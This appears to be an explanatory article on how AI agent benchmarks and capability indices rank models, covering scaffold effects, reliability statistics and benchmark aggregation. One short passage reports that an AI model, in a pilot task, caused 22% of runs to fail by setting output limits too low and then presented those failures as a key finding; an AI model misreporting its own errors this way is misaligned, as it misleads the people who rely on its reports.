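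It can be hard to tell which part of a scaffold is responsible for an agent's performance. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, explains that an earlier agent wrote the game's rules as a program, simplified that program on a schedule, and checked that it reproduced every past observation exactly. Rodionov built four versions of the agent to separate the effects of these features, starting with one that only takes notes in text.

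Hidden games provide a better check. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first prize in the mid-year round of its competition to Tufa Labs, whose agent lets a small open model write and run Python as it plays. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-place entrant got its best result with all of the scaffold's extra machinery switched off, and warned that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. These reports support ARC Prize's suspicion of tools made for particular games, but they are not evidence that general facilities such as memory or the ability to run code have the same weakness.

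### The dispute over neutrality

ARC Prize wants to exclude human effort aimed at the benchmark. Chollet's 2019 paper argues that if an engineer works out the answer to an IQ question and writes a program that produces it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. A scaffold full of strategies for ARC-AGI-3 would raise a model's score without helping it on other tasks. ARC Prize would rather test a model the way it tests members of the public, who start out knowing nothing about the games. A shared minimal interface also makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models.

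OpenAI replies that retained reasoning and compaction are not strategies for these games. It trained its models to work with them, and ChatGPT and Codex use both. A test without them measures a configuration that users of those products never encounter, so OpenAI recommends evaluations that match real use.

Chollet largely accepted the distinction. According to The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies' settings differ, and considered it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. The concern is reasonable, because a company's better compaction method raises only its own models' scores. Whether the score should include that advantage again depends on whether the test compares products or models.

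The official scaffold may not have been equally fair to all companies either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played under different conditions in July, even though both scores were official.

ARC Prize gives models no tools, but it cannot see whether a model uses its own tools behind a company's interface. A memory feature therefore counts as part of the model if the company builds it in, and as outside help if a customer has to add it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper expects the best general ideas to move from outside help into the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's model o1. Such a technique becomes acceptable on the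 official leaderboard once it is built in, even if it works exactly as it did before.

The comparison with people partly supports using the adapter. ARC Prize aims to test humans and AIs by the same procedure, and the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next but had no scratch pad or code interpreter. When ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A scaffold that retains reasoning but offers no code interpreter seems closer to the human conditions than either PRO-LONG or the standard scaffold. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its visible notes.

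Human effort can still affect scores when scaffolds are restricted, because developers can train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned the benchmark or the code. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones partly to make such training less useful, but testing with the standard scaffold cannot reveal the training, because its effects are already part of the model.

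## How reliably agent leaderboards rank models

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can affect one model's performance. To test whether scaffolds also change how models rank against each other, we need results for many models in more than one scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, has collected such results since 2025. A reanalysis from October 2026 found that its rankings of model–scaffold combinations are very reliable, but its rankings of models alone are much less reliable on most of its benchmarks.

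### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. A run is one attempt at one task by a model in a scaffold. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. In CORE-Bench Hard, for example, an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Before this study, four or more of these models had been run in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

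A specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 software repairs. A scaffold that helps nearly every model does not necessarily change how the models rank.

Online Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Claude models did better on it with the Browser-Use scaffold, which automates a web browser, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The benchmark's top two entries on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* are GPT-5 in SeeAct, which scored 42.3% and cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Testing every model in only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

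A new scaffold can also change how much progress a benchmark seems to show. The best score on CORE-Bench Hard with the specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, was 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% with Claude Code as the scaffold, and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The team declared the benchmark solved. It has since paused adding new models to HAL, so the results cover models from 2025 and earlier.

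### How generalizability theory divides the variance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book on the dependability of tests. Scores vary for several reasons, and which of them count as error depends on the purpose of the comparison. If several examiners mark the same essays, a strict one lowers every mark without changing the order, but one who dislikes a particular student's style changes that student's rank.

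*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the October 2026 reanalysis by Michael Hardy and colleagues, applies this theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Of these, 29,923 come from HAL and cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each level of reasoning effort counted as a separate model. The rest come from 13 benchmarks in Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. The table shows how the sources of variance count for two purposes. It assumes that all systems are tested on the same tasks and, when only the models are compared, with the same scaffolds.

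| Source of variance | Example | Ranking models | Ranking model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model is better throughout | Signal | Signal |
| Task | A task is hard for everyone | Cancels out | Cancels out |
| Scaffold | A scaffold helps every model equally | Cancels out | Signal |
| Model and scaffold | Claude models do better in Browser-Use | Error | Signal |
| Model and task | A model is unusually good at one task | Error | Error |
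| Scaffold and task | A scaffold's search tool helps on one task | Cancels out | Error |
| Remainder | Chance, and effects of a particular model, scaffold and task together | Error | Error |

The reliability coefficient is the signal's share of the signal and error combined. For a ranking of models it is

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

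Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance from the table, where M stands for model, T for task, S for scaffold and e for the remainder. Every model attempts $n_T$ tasks in each of $n_S$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but not $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$, the error from models that suit some scaffolds better than others.

Suppose the model variance and the model–scaffold variance are both 1. With unlimited tasks, reliability is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, for two scaffolds and 1/(1 + 1/10), or 0.91, for ten. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen pair of models is ranked correctly about 80% of the time with two scaffolds and 90% with ten.

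The next table adds a model–task variance of 1 and a remainder of 3.29, the fixed value in Hardy and colleagues' statistical model.

| Scaffolds | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Testing each model on 500 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.50, while testing it on 50 tasks in each of ten scaffolds gives 0.89 with the same number of runs.

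For a ranking of model–scaffold pairs, more of the variance counts as signal:

$$R_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2 + (\sigma_{MT}^2 + \sigma_{ST}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n_T}$$

If the two additional variances are also 1, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.97. With two scaffolds, the same results would rank the models alone with a reliability of only 0.64.

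Hardy and colleagues also measure whether two scaffolds put the same models in the same order on the same tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MS}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_T}$$

A model's strength on particular tasks counts as signal here because both scaffolds are run on the same tasks. In the 50-task example, agreement between the scaffolds is 0.49.

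### Reliability on the nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these coefficients for each HAL benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model–scaffold pairs | Models alone | Models alone, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
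| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed model–scaffold pairs, so someone choosing between finished products can trust the broad order on any of these benchmarks. For models alone, it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. At 0.148, a ranking would put a random pair of models in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

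The number of tasks explains little of the difference in reliability between leaderboards. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the lowest reliability for models, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 and the highest. The largest gain in reliability from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service.

Agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of models ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is consistent with the split that Kapoor and colleagues saw between Claude and OpenAI models. Claude Code raised scores dramatically on CORE-Bench Hard, so scaffolds can rank models very similarly and still produce very different scores.

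If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The estimated variance between models is about 0.61. Some models do unusually well on one benchmark, or in one scaffold on that benchmark, which adds about 0.57 of error variance with a single benchmark but only 0.06 with nine. Another 0.13 comes from how well models suit the scaffold in general, and adding benchmarks does not reduce it. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is therefore 0.61/1.31, or about 0.46, for one benchmark and 0.61/0.80, or about 0.76, for nine.

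Pooling also saves money, because few tasks per benchmark are enough. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks from each benchmark 500 times and compared the resulting rankings with the one from all tasks. The average correlation was 0.93, at an estimated 82% lower cost, and the same model came first in 83% of draws. However, a pooled ranking may be less useful to a company that wants a customer-service agent and cares little about how well a model solves programming puzzles. Many neighbouring models in the pooled ranking also have close to even odds of being in the wrong order.

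### Limits of the estimates

Each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, so estimates of how much scaffolds differ in their effects on models are imprecise. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues can therefore conclude that scaffolds agree more on CORE-Bench Hard, but not precisely how much more.

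In the extreme case of USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has 13 models but only 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The estimate for USACO therefore depends heavily on the analysis's starting assumptions. The scaffolds are also not a random sample, because developers made many of them for the benchmark they are used on.

The largest gain from unlimited tasks, 0.097 on TAU-bench Airline, has a separate problem. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one of the benchmark's scaffolds contained real test tasks among its worked examples, and excluded it from their results. Hardy and colleagues list that scaffold among the three in their data.

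SciCode's reliability is high partly because the analysis measures success in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On that scale, the step from 1% to 2% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%. No model scores above 10% on SciCode, and a single task out of 65 separates its first and third entries. In the reanalysis, SciCode's reliability is lower when calculated from raw success rates.

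Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A set of very similar models has a small $\sigma_M^2$ and so a low coefficient, even on a good test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports a related measure of consistency on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The measure was 0.994 across all 134 entries, 0.722 among the top twenty and 0.475 among the top ten.

### Evidence that scaffolds reorder models

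On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was run in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points. Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's spread may come from revisions to the scaffolds. Three entries that paired it with the same scaffold, epam-ai-run, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks on different dates.

The same audit tested whether switching between two scaffolds had the same effect on two models. In six of nine tests, the effects differed after correction for the number of tests. In two, the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other. This is good evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model, but it doesn't mean that the models' ranking changed. If model P scores 60 in scaffold A and 50 in scaffold B, while model Q scores 30 and 35, each model does best in a different scaffold,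 but P leads in both.

A controlled experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* found that model rankings changed with the scaffold. It ran three models of similar ability twice each on 100 SWE-bench tasks, using three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks, the improved one managed context better and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work.

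| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model leads in each column, and no pair of models keeps the same order in all three scaffolds. But the gaps are small. In the improved scaffold, Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by one success in 200 attempts. The researchers also chose models with similar scores, for which reversals are most likely. The experiment shows that the scaffold can matter more than the choice between closely matched models, but it is weak evidence that any particular reversal would happen again.

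The evidence for the other reported reversals is even weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a TAU-bench experiment in which changing the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The reversal between MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro comes from a leaderboard published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The added search tool reportedly raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models received it, their gains differed by no more than about 0.1 points, so they must have been almost tied without it. If only one received it, the comparison was unequal because the models were tested with different tools.

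### Evidence that the order is stable

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* seems to suggest the opposite, since its rankings remained reliable for agents with new scaffolds. The study tested whether a small selection of tasks could replace a full benchmark. For each scaffold, it set aside the agents using that scaffold, selected tasks based on the other agents' results, and compared how the selected tasks and the full benchmark ranked the agents it had set aside. One selection method kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of the other agents had solved.

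*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* ranked agents with new scaffolds using a subset of the benchmark's tasks. With the best method of selecting tasks, this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the full-benchmark ranking, which means that the two agreed on 90% of pairs of agents. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate. The result shows that fewer tasks can rank model–scaffold pairs, which fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that such rankings are reliable. But each agent kept its own scaffold in both rankings, so the result does not test whether models keep their order when they move to another scaffold.

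The other main evidence for stability is the additive model that closely fits 20 results from SWE-bench. However, an additive model can fit closely even when the models' order changes between scaffolds. One explains about 91% of the variation in the three-by-three table above, where each scaffold has a different leader. It fits well because the scaffolds' averages differ by 10 points and the models' averages by less than 2, so nearly all the variation it explains is between scaffolds. A close fit is therefore weak evidence about the small differences between models that determine their order.

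### How the order can survive large shifts

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites HAL results in which changing the scaffold lowered two models' scores equally and a third's by more. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, moving from SWE-Agent to the general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led by 22. The third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, falling about 14 points relative to both. Comparing only the first two models would suggest that the scaffold did not affect the ranking.

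Losses that a scaffold causes equally in both models cancel out, so a reversal depends on the gap between the models and the part of the scaffold's effect they don't share. Suppose that part varies independently for each model, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two models whose general levels differ by 1 point would then appear in the wrong order in about 41% of scaffolds. This would fall to about 24% for a gap of 3 points and 1% for a gap of 10.

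A leaderboard with a wide range of models can therefore keep nearly the same overall order while the top models change rank. The top models may be too close to rank reliably even without a change of scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared each of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified with the next one down and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. On the full SWE-bench test, which has 2,294 tasks and had entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

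### Disclosing, sharing or varying the scaffold

Readers cannot separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's if they don't know which model and scaffold were used. Only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model label. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" that lists an agent's tools, step limits, memory, retry rules, checks and permissions. Disclosure lets readers see when a comparison is mismatched, but not how the models would have ranked under equal conditions.

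One way to equalise conditions is to run every model in the same scaffold. SWE-bench does this with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model a command line and no other tools, and now shows these results by default for its Verified tasks. The ranking holds for that scaffold. If readers take it as a ranking of models in general, its reliability can be no higher than the limit for a single scaffold, which was 0.50 in the worked example. A shared scaffold also doesn't help distinguish models that have nearly solved the test. In September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) all used mini-SWE-agent and scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. If each score covers all 500 tasks, first and third place are four tasks apart.

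A shared scaffold also determines how much of the work the model does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* shows this with ComtradeBench, where agents download trade records from an unreliable source and clean them. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. It treated every model equally, but seven models produced identical submissions on one task and so could not be ranked on it. When the models had to do the scaffold's jobs themselves, their scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1.

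Testers can instead vary the scaffold deliberately. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends testing at least two models in each of two scaffolds and counting how often the models change order. Such a small grid can reveal a reversal but gives a very poor estimate of how common reversals are. Hardy and colleagues recommend estimating which source of error is largest before adding more tests. For most of HAL's benchmarks, adding a third or fourth scaffold would make model rankings more reliable than adding hundreds of tasks would.

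## The Epoch Capabilities Index and other ways to combine benchmarks

Pooling HAL's agent benchmarks made its model rankings more reliable. Some indices go further and reduce dozens of benchmarks to one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. A statistical model infers how hard each benchmark is from the results, so nobody sets the weights by hand. The index works well if models differ mainly in one general ability. If they also have different strengths, the ranking still depends on which benchmarks it includes.

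### Models and benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark only distinguishes between models whose ability is close to its difficulty, and few models have scores on all the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the possible scores were missing. Averaging each model's available scores would have compared models on different benchmarks.

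The index borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise around that point.

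Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model K scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second must be 10 points harder. Model J, tested only on the first, scores 73%, and model L, tested only on the second, scores 50%. Each result is 10 points above K, so J and L tie, although they have no benchmark in common and their scores differ by 23 percentage points. But the tie depends on K, the only model tested on both. If K's developers had trained it for the first benchmark, the second would look harder than it is, and L would be rated too high.

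Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other model. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The first two rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two follow from the formula.

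| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models at 140 and 150 far better than WeirdML does, but it can barely distinguish 170 from 174. One can work out from Epoch's formulas roughly how much a benchmark influences a model's estimate:

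$$\text{influence} \propto \frac{\alpha_b^2 \, \mu_{m,b}(1 - \mu_{m,b})}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ measures the noise in the benchmark's scores. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts nearly six times as much as WeirdML for a model at 150, but only a fifth as much for a model at 174. So the index does have weights, and they differ from model to model. The order at the top depends mostly on the few benchmarks that the best models have not yet solved.

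The statistical model also treats every score as separate evidence, so when two benchmarks are nearly identical, it counts much the same evidence twice. The scores also weren't all produced under the same conditions. Ho and colleagues ran some tests themselves, consistently, but took other scores from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models.

### How much one factor explains

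The best argument for a single ranking is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median differed by only about 0.1 between pairs from the same category (such as mathematics) and pairs from different categories.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. Factor analysis is similar, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that it models each benchmark's own error separately, whereas principal components include that error.

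Estimates of the first factor's share come from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
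| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those made since 2023 | About 50% |

The figure of 90% is based on very little data, and the same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The two middle rows both use data from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent. Epoch's share is the lowest, perhaps because its benchmarks include video, games and computer use, or because Epoch had to fill in many missing scores with estimates.

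Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark would rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, and Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. In data from July 2026, Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor still accounted for 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, so it does not only reflect newer models being better.

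Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure something that the others don't. These benchmarks didn't form a separate factor, but when Zhu predicted a model's score on one of them from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than one. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. This result came from linear prediction methods, while the single factor did better with methods that use decision trees. There is therefore some evidence for extra dimensions, but it is weak, at least across the whole range of models.

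Benchmarks agree less often about models of similar ability. If scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put about 77% of randomly chosen pairs of models in the same order, but most of those pairs are far apart in ability. When two models have nearly the same general ability, the common factor cannot separate them, and their order on each benchmark depends on whatever else that benchmark measures.

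### The "Claudiness" factor

Epoch's second component gives a good idea of what the first leaves out. Agent tasks have large positive weights, including The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. The large negative weights are on vision tests, such as VideoMME (−0.35), and on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern at once and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

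The component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. But Ho and colleagues found something similar by comparing models' actual scores with the index's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. More recently, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indices for different subjects:

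| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

So an index with more software tests could have put Fable first.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise all scores together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in a contingent world a high index score would be a poor guide to performance on tasks developers have not worked on.

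Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, though it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real work

Something close to that test took place in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then compared both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

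*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round in October, describes the method. The tasks are ones Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and require a model to gather context and use tools. Graders check the results by hand against a list of criteria that would also apply to an employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the criteria, and only work that scored 100% would be acceptable without changes.

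The errors differ from those on most benchmarks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart.

If the ECI's formula held exactly, two tied models would have the same expected score on every task. The gap between scores of 65% and 82% corresponds to about 11 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or about 4 on one with ARC-AGI's. A difference in kind between the models that the index leaves out could explain this gap. But the sample is small. The October round covered five categories of work, and if November's did too, a few categories could account for most of the gap. If Fable's lead varies between categories with a standard deviation of 20 points,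 the 95% interval for its average lead across five categories would run from about −8 to 42 points.

The October results also differ from November's. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, in line with their similar ECI scores. The choice of tasks affects this comparison too. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so neither Fable nor any other model that could do it gets credit for it. The criteria may also differ in difficulty, so a model that meets 65% of them may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. These tasks are good evidence of how well models do one research organisation's work, but weak evidence of which model is better in general.

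Other evaluations published that month did not settle the order either:

| Evaluation | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable first, Astra second |
| GDPx | Astra first |
| Tasks from Epoch's work | Fable ahead by 17 points |

Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same benchmarks in the same scaffold, which avoids the ECI's problem of missing and mismatched scores. Its index combines nine evaluations, and Fable ranked first with a score of 65. The ranking does not account for time or cost. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task.

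GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Astra came first even though they consider it bad at software engineering. If the fields count equally, software makes up only 1/11 of the total, so this weakness lowers Astra's score only a little. It would lower the score far more in an index that consisted largely of coding tests.

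### Training for the type of task

Two equally able models can also score differently because one was trained more on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from cheating, such as training on leaked test questions, which compromises the test. For example, a developer who knows that popular benchmarks use multiple-choice questions might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data. The developer has done nothing wrong, but the model gains an advantage over models without the same training.

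Researchers studied more than 50 openly available models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing in training. The lead was several points on MMLU and more than twice as large on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar problems. The older models gained more, which eliminated the newer models' lead.

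A second experiment supports this explanation. On two other tests, ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did have an advantage. The questions required the same knowledge in both formats, so the newer models must have been better prepared for the multiple-choice format.

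Benchmarks can rank models differently when the models have had unequal practice for them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks by training every model on practice material for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Rankings were then much more similar across benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences in scores.

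This is the best experimental support for a general ranking, because it removes a source of disagreement instead of averaging over it. It also suggests that some apparent specialisation, perhaps including some of Claudiness, comes from preparation. But using the method requires permission to train the models, which outsiders generally don't have for the leading commercial ones. Training all models equally is also a choice of test conditions, one that favours models that learn quickly from that kind of training.

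### Nash averaging

Even with equal preparation, an index counts some abilities twice if its benchmarks overlap. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to choose weights that copies cannot distort. They imagine a game between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each may choose at random, with probabilities $p_i$ for the agents and $w_j$ for the tasks. If $S_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s score on task $j$, the players are looking for

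$$\max_{p} \min_{w} \sum_{i,j} p_i \, w_j \, S_{ij}$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. The method uses the task player's probabilities as the weights. If there are several solutions, it uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

Agents A and B from the first example scored 0.9 and 0.5 in the first environment, and 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. The task player has to make the two agents tie, since the agent player would otherwise always pick the better one. As before, they tie when the first environment has 3/7 of the weight. The agent player picks A with probability 1/7 and B with probability 6/7, and never picks C, which both of the others dominate.

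Now add an exact copy of the second environment:

| Environments | Method | Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Plain average | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Two | Nash average | 3/7, 4/7 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| With the copy | Plain average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| With the copy | Nash average | 3/7, 2/7, 2/7 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

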